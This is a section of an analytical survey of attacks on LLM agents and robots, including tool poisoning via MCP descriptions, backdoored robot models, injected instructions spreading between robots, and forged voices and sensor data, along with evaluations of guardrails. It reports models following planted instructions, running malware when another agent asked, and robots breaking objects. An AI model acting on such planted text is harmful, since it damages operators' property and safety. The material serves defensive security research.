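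How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends heavily on the size of the training set. A fine-tuning set with ten tasks and 50 clean demonstrations of each needs only 56 poisoned ones to reach GoBA's 10 per cent. Reaching the same share in OpenVLA's original training set of 970,000 demonstrations would take about 108,000. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a backdoor that needs only 1 per cent, but for OpenVLA's original training set that would still mean about 9,800 recordings of a robot doing the wrong thing. Small, specialised datasets are therefore the more practical target.

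The choice of trigger also limits the attacker. A blue mug wouldn't arouse suspicion, but in a warehouse with a coffee machine, one would soon activate the backdoor by accident and reveal that something was wrong. With a rarer object as the trigger, the backdoor would stay hidden through months of normal work, but the attacker would have to get that object in front of the robot's camera.

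## Experiments on tools, other agents and forged media

An attacker who has hidden a trigger in a robot's model still has to get the right object in front of the robot's camera. The agent that supervises the warehouse is easier to reach remotely, because it gets its information through software, some of it run by other companies.

Suppose this agent also controls the warehouse's cold store. A manager asks it to get the store ready for a delivery of fish. The agent reads the descriptions of its tools and picks one that searches the supplier's catalogue. The tool returns a storage temperature of 2°C. The agent asks another agent, which manages the building's electricity, whether the refrigeration can run at full power. The first agent then sends a setpoint of 2°C to the refrigeration controller.

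### What software checks and what the agent takes on trust

The agent reaches its tools through MCP. Each tool server sends a list of its tools, giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The agent's software copies this list into the text that the language model reads before it responds. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, then the software sends the call and adds the server's reply to the same text.

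| Step | What software can verify | What somebody or something takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager makes a request | The manager's login | Nobody else is using the manager's account |
| The agent reads a tool description | Which server sent it | The description is accurate and contains no orders for the agent |
| The agent calls the catalogue tool | The agent's permission to use it | The call serves the manager's request |
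| The server replies | Which server replied, and that the temperature is a number | 2°C is correct, and nobody has planted text in the catalogue |
| The electricity agent answers | Which agent answered, if the operator has set this up | Nobody has misled the electricity agent |
| The agent sends the setpoint | The command came from the agent and is within the controller's limits | The agent had a good reason for it |

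The middle column shows the best case, since Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for systems that use it. For example, the agent's software must not use a credential from one authorisation service with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes six such changes and notes that all apply ideas long familiar from other web services. The changes make credentials harder to misuse, but they don't help the agent judge whether a genuine server's reply is true.

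Checking the format has the same limit. A server can declare that its tool returns a number, and the agent's software can reject anything else. This would keep planted sentences out of the temperature field, but a wrong number would still get through.

MCP also lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only, and the agent's software can use the label to decide whether to ask a person before calling a tool. The official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that "an untrusted server can lie" in these labels. It adds that most agent software trusts a server simply because someone installed it. *Breaking the Protocol*, an analysis from January 2026, found no requirement in MCP for servers to prove the capabilities they claim, and lists this as a weakness.

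Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. This works well for an office assistant about to delete a file, but an agent that adjusts equipment all night would request approval so often that the operator would probably stop reading the requests.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in a tool's description. The warehouse might install a free weather tool whose description includes a false rule about refrigeration. The agent reads the rule as soon as it connects to the tool's server, so it may apply the rule to the cold store even if it never uses the tool.

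*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes this kind of attack as having no analogue in traditional software, which is true of ordinary programs because they don't read each other's descriptions and change their behaviour in response. But a forged page in an equipment manual could mislead a human operator in the same way, and a malicious tool server is a supply-chain problem like tampered firmware.

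*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often tool poisoning works. It used 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and 1,348 test cases, with a poisoned tool description added to the text that each model read. The user's request was always harmless. An attack succeeded if the model chose a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted, so the poisoned tool never had to run.

Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, with a high of 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3 per cent, so nearly all the failed attacks failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted instruction or calling the poisoned tool itself. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may detect such attacks more often.

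In about half of the test cases, as in the cold store example, the poisoned description changes an input to another tool. That input might be the recipient of an email in the test, and would be the setpoint in the warehouse. Almost none of the instructions that older tests had planted in tools' replies worked when moved to a tool's description, so a good result against one of these routes is weak evidence about the other.

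MCPTox's examples involve files and email, not machinery. In an example from *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), an agent copies a phone number out of a personal file. *MCPSecBench* (2025) counts an attack as successful if it causes a violation of the protocol's specification, whether or not it does any damage.

A tool call that reaches a machine can still have no physical effect. *PLCBench* (2026) tests AI agents on real industrial controllers connected to a process that responds to them. It notes that a controller may accept a new value that has nothing to do with the process, its own program may overwrite the value, or the change may be too brief to matter. The agents in these tests are the attackers, so the results don't measure how often someone could trick a plant's own agent.

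The cold store illustrates the problem of brief changes. Suppose that every minute its temperature T moves 1 per cent of the way towards the setpoint S:

T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.01(S − T(t))

MCPTox would count an attack that raises a cold store's setpoint from 2°C to 15°C as a success regardless of how long the change lasts. The store warms by only 0.6°C if the controller's program restores the setpoint after five minutes, but it reaches 14.9°C and the fish spoils if nobody restores it for eight hours.

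### The confused deputy

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) considers an attacker who can't change the tool server or the model but can put text in a source that a tool later reads. In the warehouse, this could be anyone who can edit the fish supplier's catalogue. If the agent follows a planted sentence and raises the setpoint, it does so with its own valid permission, so the controller logs an authorised command.

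Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy because it uses authority from one party on behalf of another. The problem is older than language models, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a version that doesn't involve one. Some MCP servers connect many users' software to an outside service under a single shared identity. The outside service may keep a record of a user's earlier consent to that identity, which an attacker's software can then exploit. The remedy is for the MCP server to ask for consent separately for each piece of software.

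That remedy works because the system was failing to distinguish two identities. In the catalogue attack, every identity is correct, since the supplier's server did send the reply and the warehouse's agent did send the command. The error is in the agent's reason for sending the command, which a credential doesn't record.

An attacker can also use one agent to exploit another's permissions. Suppose the electricity agent has no access to the refrigeration controls but can ask the supervising agent to change the temperature. An attacker who misleads the electricity agent can then change the cold store's temperature through the supervising agent's permissions. Hatami and colleagues cite a warning that combining MCP with protocols for delegating work between agents can bypass the intended separation in this way.

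The MCP blog cites programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an attacker can steal data through an agent whose tools let it access private information, read untrusted content and send messages out. For physical harm, the agent only has to read untrusted content and control equipment, because it doesn't need to send anything out. The cold store agent needs both capabilities to do its job.

### Requests from other agents

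Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are less careful when a request comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, they tried to get 18 models to install and run malware on a virtual machine. The instruction came directly from a user, from a poisoned document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document.

| Source of the instruction | Models that ran the malware at least once |
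| --- | --- |
| A user | 17 of 18 |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models obey requests from other agents that they refuse from people. Only Llama 4's results support this, because every other model also ran the malware when a user asked. Three models (Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) resisted the poisoned document but obeyed another agent.

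The researchers also tried six versions of each attack up to three times each, and labelled a model vulnerable if any of those runs succeeded. Over 18 runs, a model that obeys one time in 20 would get that label about 60 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60). The table therefore can't show how much more often models obeyed another agent than a user.

Something other than trust between agents may explain the result. The agent that ran the malware was assigned to carry out the other agent's instructions, and it received the bare command without the surrounding text meant to persuade it. A better test would give the same agent the same message and change only the stated sender. The explanation may matter little to an operator, though, because a company could easily build its own system in which one agent reads input and another carries out the first agent's instructions.

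Five models recognised the malware as malicious but still ran it for a user. The researchers suggest that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. If that holds for refrigeration controls, an operator can't rely on the agent's judgement and should limit what the tool can do. But this experiment involved no physical equipment, and the models are from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Instructions that spread between robots

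Two experiments from 2026 come closer to physical machines, although both used simulated robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested a system in which a single GPT-4o-mini model chose the actions of several kitchen robots that had to put food in a fridge. The researchers added text to the reported observations of one robot, Alice, telling it to break a mug and an egg.

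The other robot, Bob, saw no such text but took part in the breakage in all five runs. When the researchers gave the text to Bob instead, Alice never took part. They explain this by the order of the prompt, saying the model chooses Alice's action before it reaches the text about Bob. That can't be right as stated, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it writes the first action. The order may matter for some other reason, but five runs are few, and in a repeat of the test with Alice, Bob took part in only three of five runs.

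In 13 of 30 runs with two or three robots, the team did some or all of what the attacker wanted and still put all the food away. An operator who checked only whether the robots had finished their task would not have noticed the attack.

Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the spread in all five runs. The robots still shared a memory, which the researchers exploited by presenting the breakage as a way to protect the food. The false story entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four, but it led Bob to break the egg in only one. Li and colleagues call such attacks memory poisoning and warn that they can make unsafe behaviour persist.

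In the original design, one model controlled both robots, so Bob's behaviour doesn't show that one robot can persuade another. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested robots that each had their own model and could exchange messages. The attacker could talk to only one robot. The simulated jobs were patrolling a warehouse, working in a hospital and escorting dangerous cargo.

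The researchers recorded 832 unsafe events. The robot the attacker spoke to triggered 320 of them, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the other 512 (62 per cent). About one event in ten came after at least five relays. In the escort scenario, all the robots running Kimi K2 were compromised within about three rounds. GPT-5.1 earned a perfect security score when tested on a single robot, but the attack still spread between robots that used it.

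Some of the paper's other scores sound worse than they are. "Obedience" reached 1.00, but it counts only messages that the robot had already accepted, so a robot that refused most of the attacker's messages could still get a perfect score. "Stealthiness" is the share of all messages that the robots, rather than the attacker, sent to each other. A score of 0.81 therefore means the attacker sent 19 per cent of the messages, and it doesn't measure whether a guard would have missed the attack. The paper also describes its scenarios as "real world", but all the experiments took place in simulation, according to its ethics statement.

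Much larger outbreaks are possible among software agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single altered image jailbroke more than a million agents as they passed it on. If each affected agent passes such an image to one new agent per round, it would reach a million agents in 20 rounds (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). This is only an analogy for a robot fleet, because a warehouse has far fewer robots and they may communicate only with the fleet server. In that case, the attacker has to get the message past the server but can then reach every robot at once.

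### Fake robots and false reports

An attacker can also join a fleet under invented names, known as a Sybil attack. Suppose the fleet server closes an aisle when most nearby robots report a blockage. Five real robots report a clear aisle, but an attacker registers six fake ones that all report a blockage. The server closes the aisle, and the real robots take a longer route past the packing stations.

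The classic defence is to give each robot a certificate tied to its hardware, so an attacker needs a real robot for every vote. A certificate proves who sent a report but not that the report is true. This limitation matters most in cooperative driving, where vehicles exchange reports of their actions by radio.

Suppose two lorries drive at 20 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres, which is safe only because the leader announces its braking. The leader brakes, but an attacker who controls its radio keeps reporting a steady speed. The lorry behind notices half a second later, through its own radar, and brakes equally hard. It needs an extra

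20 × 0.5 = 10 metres

to stop, and hits the leader. If the second lorry had never trusted the messages, it would have kept a longer gap.

These two examples are illustrations rather than experiments, and neither requires an AI agent. Language models could make false reports harder to check. A robot can check a reported speed with radar, but no sensor can confirm another robot's claim that the manager has cancelled an order.

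### Cloned voices and false camera pictures

An attacker may prefer to imitate the manager. Some systems check a speaker's identity by converting a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice and comparing it with a stored list. If a is the stored list and b is the new one, a common measure of similarity is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and the system accepts the speaker if s is above a threshold. The threshold has to be low enough to admit the manager with a cold. Voice-cloning software typically starts from a numerical description of the same kind, as Hatami and colleagues explain, and generates speech to match it. The forger and the checker are therefore aiming at nearly the same target, and a good clone could score higher than the manager does on a bad day.

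Asking the speaker to repeat an unexpected phrase defeats an old recording. It is less useful against software that can generate any sentence in the manager's voice, unless the software is too slow. Hatami and colleagues recommend combining such challenges with a search for traces of generation in the audio. For images and video, detectors trained on the output of older generators do worse on the output of newer ones, so operators need to keep their detectors up to date.

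Forged media can also deceive the person supervising the agent. Suppose the agent asks the night operator to approve a setpoint of 15°C. The operator gets a forged call in the manager's voice, saying that the fish delivery has been cancelled, and a forged camera feed shows an empty cold store. On this evidence, the operator could reasonably approve the change. Hatami and colleagues warn that forged evidence could defeat human approval in this way. They base the warning on what the technology can do rather than on a trial with real operators. The operator could guard against this by calling the manager back on a known number or looking inside the store.

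Getting a false picture into a camera feed usually takes a conventional breach. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes how an attacker on the network link between a robot and a language model in the cloud can alter the sensor data sent to the model, for example by replacing an obstacle with a clear path, or the commands sent back. An attacker who can change the commands has little need to forge a picture, but a forged picture makes the decision that led to an accident look reasonable in the records, which could delay the discovery of the attack. Authenticating the data on the link protects against both kinds of tampering.

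### Generated readings compared with replay

Hatami and colleagues call deepfakes a new generation of sensor spoofing, because a generative model can produce sensor readings that fit the physics but never occurred. Stuxnet instead replayed recordings of normal readings. Both methods require control of the channel that carries the readings. A generative model doesn't help the attacker gain that control, but it could help the attacker stay hidden after conditions change, when a recording may no longer match them.

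Suppose an attacker has switched off the cold store's refrigeration and is replaying an hour of readings from a day when the store was at 4°C. An operator lowers the setpoint to 2°C. According to the earlier equation, the store should cool to 3.1°C within an hour, but the replayed readings stay at 4°C. The residual grows to 0.9°C and sets off an alarm with a 0.5°C threshold. A generated trace would fall to 3.1°C on schedule, with realistic noise, and the residual would stay close to zero.

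The attacker doesn't need a generative model to do this. The cooling equation is one line long, and Smith's covert attack of 2011 used the same idea, calculating the expected readings and sending them to the controller. For a thermometer, the main advantage of a generative model is that it can learn the store's behaviour from recordings, so the attacker doesn't have to work out the equation. The attacker still has to see the new setpoint, or the forged readings will respond to it no better than a replay would.

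Generated readings also have to agree with every measurement the attacker doesn't control, as in Liu and colleagues' attack on power grids. If the electricity meter shows the refrigeration is off while the thermometer shows the store getting colder, the operator has good reason to send someone to look.

A generative model helps an attacker most when forging sensor data that no simple equation describes. A camera in the cold store records people, boxes, shadows and frost on the door. If a worker switches on the light, a replayed video stays dark, and calculating the right picture from physical laws would be very hard. A video generator could produce a plausible picture, and might also show the worker walking in. It would have to do so within a fraction of a second and keep every box in the right place, because the operator can compare the picture with the stock list.

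## Tests of defences under real-time limits

Defences must also meet real-time deadlines. One method that Hatami and colleagues review for exposing forged recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The protection relay in their example, which must disconnect a faulty power line before the fault does damage, would complete 3,750 to 5,000 of its 4-millisecond cycles in that time. The method could still authenticate an operator's command, because a person giving an order can usually wait 20 seconds.

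A good test of a defence therefore measures the share of attacks that still succeed, how much legitimate work the defence blocks, and how much delay it adds. It also lets the attacker adapt by studying the defence and changing the attack to get past it, though few tests do all of this.

### Mains frequency as evidence of origin

The slow method relies on small changes in the frequency of the electricity supply. Alternating current nominally completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the frequency drifts slightly as supply and demand change. The drift is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, and nobody can predict it. Audio and video recordings can pick it up, so a genuine recording may contain a trace of when it was made.

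ANCHOR-Grid, the case study in Hatami and colleagues' survey, uses this trace to protect a digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real grid. Operators use the twin to make decisions, so an attacker who corrupts it can mislead them. ANCHOR-Grid compares the frequency pattern in the incoming data with the real grid's and raises an alarm if they don't match.

| Condition | Attacks detected | False alarms |
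| --- | --- | --- |
| Occasional attacks | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Frequent attacks | 97.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% added noise | 96.5% | – |
| 20% added noise | 88% | – |
| Replayed signal, 120 seconds old | 98.5% | – |
| Replayed signal, 5 seconds old | 94% | – |

Even these small false-alarm rates produce many alarms on a grid that runs all day. At one independent check a second, or 86,400 a day, a rate of 0.2 per cent produces about 173 false alarms a day and a rate of 1.5 per cent about 1,296. If an operator needs two minutes to investigate each one, investigating them would take almost six hours of work a day at the lower rate and 43 hours at the higher one.

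An engineer could reduce false alarms by ignoring any alarm that the next check doesn't confirm. At the lower rate, this would leave about one false alarm every three days (0.002² × 86,400 ≈ 0.35 a day) and delay warning of an attack by only a second. But the calculation holds only if errors are independent, and two checks a second apart share most of their data if each uses 20 seconds of signal. Checks on separate 20-second stretches would produce about 9 false alarms a day at the lower rate and 65 at the higher one, but an attack could go unnoticed for longer.

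Anyone can measure the grid's frequency at a wall socket, so an attacker can copy it into forged data. Hatami and colleagues argue that forging the frequency requires control of large parts of the grid, but only changing the real frequency does. The replay results also suggest that copying can work, since ANCHOR-Grid caught fewer five-second-old copies than two-minute-old ones. An attacker who adds the live frequency to forged data might be caught even less often.

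ANCHOR-Grid's accuracy also fell as network delays grew, from 99.9 per cent with delays under 5 milliseconds to 95 per cent at 200 milliseconds. Hatami and colleagues present it as a check on the twin, not a replacement for relays. The test included no language-model agent, so it doesn't show whether the method would stop one from acting on false data. Even a perfect match would show only that the data are current and come from the right grid, and an agent can still make a bad decision based on authentic data.

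### A limit on movement

Some defences are fast enough to run inside the control loop. One is a safety filter, which sits between the agent and the motors and reduces any command that would bring the machine too close to something. The filter works the same way whether the command came from a jailbroken planner, a backdoor or an ordinary error.

Suppose the warehouse robot is at distance d from a person and must never come closer than d_min. The margin is

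h = d − d_min

Control engineers call h a barrier function. The robot is safe while h is zero or more, and the filter keeps it that way by limiting how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. The robot may approach quickly when the margin is large, but has to slow down as it shrinks. If the robot drives at speed v straight towards a person who is standing still, d shrinks at rate v, so dh/dt = −v. Substituting this into the condition gives

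v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 1 per second, d = 1.5 metres and d_min = 0.5 metres, the cap is 1 metre per second. If the agent requests 2 metres per second, the robot drives at 1. If the robot always drives at the cap, its margin above d_min after t seconds is e^(−αt) metres, which shrinks but never reaches zero. The calculation takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one comparison, so even a very cheap processor can do it within a 4-millisecond cycle.

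The formula ignores the person's movement and the limits of the robot's brakes. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, d shrinks at v + 1, and the speed cap at a distance of 1.5 metres falls to zero. The cap also falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot must brake hard enough to stay within it. With α = 1 per second, a robot driving at the cap must slow down at a rate numerically equal to its speed. The warehouse robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it can follow the cap only at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second.

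The bigger weakness is the measurement of d. If an attacker spoofs the sensor so that it reports 3 metres instead of 1.5, the cap rises to 2.5 metres per second. At that speed the robot needs about 2.1 metres to stop, but the person is only 1.5 metres away. Even when its calculations are correct, the filter can protect people only if the measurements are trustworthy.

A fixed top speed doesn't have this weakness, because the robot can enforce it without knowing where people are. Limited to 1 metre per second, the robot can always stop within 0.33 metres of starting to brake. But the limit also slows the robot in empty aisles, where a 60-metre trip takes 60 seconds instead of 40.

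Filters like this also exist for robot arms. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VLSA, which treats the gripper and each obstacle as an ellipsoid and changes the model's movement only when a collision is imminent. The paper notes that such filters correct one movement at a time and do not review the whole plan. For example, a filter that stops the arm from hitting a worker with a bottle of bleach would not stop it from pouring the bleach into a cup.

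### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A plan checker tries to catch dangerous steps in a robot's plan. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, RoboGuard, built for the same kind of wheeled robot that RoboPAIR had jailbroken. RoboGuard has three general rules: respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A language model uses the robot's current map to turn these rules into specific constraints. For example, if the map shows a person in region 3, one constraint might be never to enter that region. This model doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't influence it.

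Ordinary software then checks each action in the robot's plan against the constraints. These are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. If the plan breaks a constraint, the software replaces it with one that doesn't. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the output always satisfies the constraints. A harmful plan can therefore get through only if the constraints are wrong or incomplete, which happened when a danger was subtle, such as a hammer that could serve as a weapon.

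The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded in simulation, with 210 trials for each attack.

| Attack | No defence | RoboGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the undefended robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also seeing the map and the constraints | – | 5.2% |

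On a real robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, in simulation and in reality, but these were easy tasks such as finding an object or inspecting an area.

Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard uses one extra model query and about 4,300 tokens, while an adaptive attacker uses 15 queries and at least 20,000 tokens. The added burden they see for attackers is small, because an attacker has to find a working request only once, while the owner has to run RoboGuard on every plan. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, so a spoofed sensor that hides a person from the map removes the constraint that protects them.

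### The same checkers in a harder test

RoboGuard did much worse when other researchers tested it. Wang and colleagues attached six guardrails, one at a time, to the GPT-4o planner in their simulated home. They used five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe tasks to measure how much the guardrails impaired normal function. Some guardrails had several versions, and the table includes only versions that read only text and have complete figures. Harm is averaged over the five jailbreaks.

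| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm done | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Time added per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 48% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 36% | 3% | Almost none |
| Llama Guard | The request | 20% | 3% | Under 1 second |
| Llama Guard | The plan | 21% | 22% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 20% | 31% | Under 1 second |
| RoboSafe | Each action, using a language model | 6% | 91% | 23 seconds |

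RoboSafe, which looks the safest in the first three columns of the table, barely distinguished attacks from safe tasks. It intervened in 93 per cent of attacks and 91 per cent of safe tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute its low rate of harm to checking every action just before the robot performs it. A simpler explanation is that it stopped the robot from finishing most tasks, whether harmful or safe. The robot completed 11 per cent of the safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail.

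RoboGuard reduced the harm from RoboPAIR only from 50 to 29 per cent, whereas in its own test the figure fell to 2.3 per cent. One likely reason is that constraints are much harder to write for the household tasks, which cover ten categories of hazard, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. RoboGuard's own test covered seven kinds of misuse of a mobile robot, such as blocking an exit.

RoboGuard also took 7.6 seconds per task. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that it is fast enough for a robot's control loop because it uses a single query, which is reasonable if they mean the slower loop in which a planner revises its plan. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover more than 11 metres in that time, so RoboGuard is too slow to decide when to brake, although it can approve a trip.

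The guardrails were worse at stopping attacks when they were shown a camera image. With the image, Llama Guard's plan check let harm through 34 per cent of the time instead of 21, though it also blocked fewer safe tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest the request looks more innocent because the image mostly shows an ordinary home. An attacker could presumably exploit this by putting reassuring text in the scene, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

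These results are probably optimistic, because the attackers didn't adapt to the guardrails. RoboPAIR, for instance, refined its requests only against the planner. The planner and the guardrails are also far from the newest models, though the ranking didn't change when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Refusing only the harmful part

A checker that can only accept or reject a whole request cannot block a harmful task without also blocking the harmless tasks in the same request. Taheri and colleagues give the example of a robot told to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. SafePlan, an earlier checker, refused both tasks. RoboGuard let the dangerous plan through because its model wrote a constraint that forbade turning the oven off, when it should have forbidden turning it on.

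Their own system, RuleGraph, splits the request into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. It writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, has a language model judge each plan, then merges the plans two at a time and checks them again. The judge doesn't see the planner's reasons, so a persuasive justification can't lead it to approve a bad plan.

Taheri and colleagues tested the three checkers with GPT-4o on 70 purely harmful requests and on 97 longer ones, most of which mixed legitimate work with one attack. In the adaptive test, the attacker saw the checker's internal decisions after every attempt.

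| Checker | Harmful requests: attack succeeded | The same, adaptive attacker | Mixed requests: attack succeeded | Mixed requests: handled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 20% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless requests, so its zero rates did not come from refusing everything. But a true success rate of about 4 per cent could still produce no successes in 70 attempts. The result also may not hold on other tasks, since RoboGuard's developers reported a very low rate too before others tried it on different tasks. These percentages describe written plans, which no robot carried out.

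RuleGraph's likely drawback is the time it takes. With eight relevant rules, it makes eight plans, then four, two and one, for a total of 15. Each plan needs at least one model call to write it and another to judge it, so the total is at least 30 calls unless some of the plans turn out to be identical. The plans at each level can run in parallel, but a rejected plan can go through as many as seven rounds.

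Much of that effort went into completing work rather than stopping attacks. When Taheri and colleagues replaced the many plans with a single one that had to satisfy every rule, only 2 of the 97 attacks succeeded, but the share of mixed requests handled correctly fell from 84 to 67 per cent. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm could get most of the protection with less effort by using the single plan.

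### Keeping orders apart from information

These checkers might not help the delivery robot that obeys a sign at the gate, because leaving a parcel at a side entrance breaks no safety rule. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem by separating whether an action is safe from whether anyone with authority asked for it.

Before the robot starts, the operator confirms a structured description of the job that specifies the robot, actions, objects, places, limits and end time. The operator then signs it digitally, so nobody can change it without the signing key. The planner can propose any action, but software compares each one with the signed job. Every piece of information has a label recording its source. Text from the camera can inform the plan, but only a newly signed job can change the destination. The robot performs an action only if the action passes both the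 check against the signed job and a separate safety check.

In the live test, Chepuri and Srivastava gave two planners signed jobs together with untrusted text, such as a printed note or an audio transcript, meant to change those jobs. Half the trials used fixed attack texts. In the other half, a second model rewrote the attack text after each of the planner's responses.

| Planner | Followed the fixed text | Followed the adaptive text | Unauthorised actions blocked |
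| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

AuthGuard-R blocked every unauthorised action from both planners, even though the planners differed greatly. The attacker adapted only to the planner, but this matters less than it did for the plan checkers because AuthGuard-R contains no language model to manipulate. To adapt to AuthGuard-R, an attacker would have to steal a key, deceive the operator or find a mistake in the signed job.

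Such a mistake occurred in an early run, when the planner sent the robot back to its base although its battery wasn't low. The software allowed this because the signed job permitted a return to base and nobody had written down the battery condition. Adding the condition fixed the problem. An operator with hundreds of jobs would probably forget other conditions, and each omission lets the attacker use an action that the signature appears to authorise.

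There is little evidence on how much defences interfere with a system's normal function. AuthGuard-R accepted all seven legitimate actions in a hand-made test, but a system that wrongly rejected a third of such actions would still accept all seven about 6 per cent of the time. The test used no simulator or robot, and Chepuri and Srivastava analysed the delay with formulas instead of measuring it. The checks mostly compare numbers and names, so they should be fast, though verifying signatures and writing logs add some time.

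The design also moves some decisions back to people. If a customer leaves a genuine note asking for parcels to be left with a neighbour, the robot has to refuse or ask for a new signed job. That is acceptable for a parcel, but a rescue robot in a collapsed building couldn't stop for a signature whenever the route changed. AuthGuard-R will also approve a delivery to the wrong room if the robot's positioning system places it outside room 101 when it is outside room 103.

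### Comparing sensors

Both the speed filter and AuthGuard-R therefore depend on accurate sensor readings. The usual way to check a sensor is to compare it with another. Suppose the robot also has a radar, and the speed filter always uses the shorter of the two distances. If the attacker makes the LiDAR report 3 metres while the radar correctly reports 1.5, the cap stays at 1 metre per second. To raise the cap, the attacker has to make both sensors overstate the distance.

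As with phantom obstacles, an attacker can use this cautious rule to stop the robot by fooling just one sensor. Stopping in an aisle wastes time, but on a motorway it could cause a crash.

Measured results for such comparisons are harder to interpret than those for plan checkers. Hatami and colleagues cite a cross-check between different types of sensor that was 96.3 per cent accurate. That figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, and the frequency of checking matters here as it did for the grid. A robot that made ten independent checks a second with that accuracy would be wrong about 22 times a minute. The figure also doesn't measure performance against an attacker who adapts by corrupting both sensors consistently, as Khan and Hasan did when they inserted matching phantoms into camera and LiDAR data. Li and colleagues list the fragility of combining sensors among the problems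 researchers have overlooked.

Cross-checks also take computing power. Hatami and colleagues rate the computing load of combining sensors in real time as high, although comparing two distances takes very little computation and only the learned methods need a powerful processor. The simple comparison may be the only cross-check a small robot can run.

### Asking a person

When sensors disagree or a detector raises an alarm, a system can ask a person for confirmation. Hatami and colleagues recommend using a separate channel, so that an attacker who controls the main network can't also forge the confirmation. A supervisor might scan a constantly changing QR code to approve a command. Because these requests interrupt people's work, Hatami and colleagues would reserve them for powerful commands and for cases in which an automatic detector has already found something suspicious.

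AuthGuard-R can require several supervisors to sign a high-risk action, which protects against one stolen key or one deceived person. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for people to take longer than the cryptography, and suggest a user study to measure the delay. *RESILAGENT* (2026), a design for power grids, uses language-model agents to combine warnings into a single explanation and prepare a response. The design includes a human checkpoint and a digital twin in which operators can simulate what would happen.

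How long a system can wait for a person to answer depends on the machine. A cold store already at the right temperature can stay there for ten minutes while the operator phones the manager. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 15 metres in the ten seconds someone takes to answer, so it has to stop first, and a relay can't wait for an answer at all.

The more serious gap is in the evidence on deception. RoboGuard's developers measured how many attacks got past it, but there is no comparable figure here for how often a cloned voice and a forged camera picture deceive supervisors. Someone could measure this by sending fake requests to trained operators during a normal shift, much as companies test their staff with fake phishing emails.

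### Official guidance

The December 2025 guidance for industrial plants from CISA and its partner agencies lists several reasons why a person may be a weaker safeguard than expected. False alarms from an AI system may cause unnecessary shutdowns, and they distract operators, which can lead to further mistakes. Operators who rely on the system may miss a danger that it missed. They may also lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which they would need if an attack forced them to switch the AI off. It can also be difficult to find out why a model made a decision, which may slow recovery from a failure.

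The agencies still want human oversight and mechanisms that bring the plant to a safe state when the AI fails. They also tell operators to test models continuously and to include AI in their incident response plans. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), published separate guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In its announcement, the NSA calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight essential.

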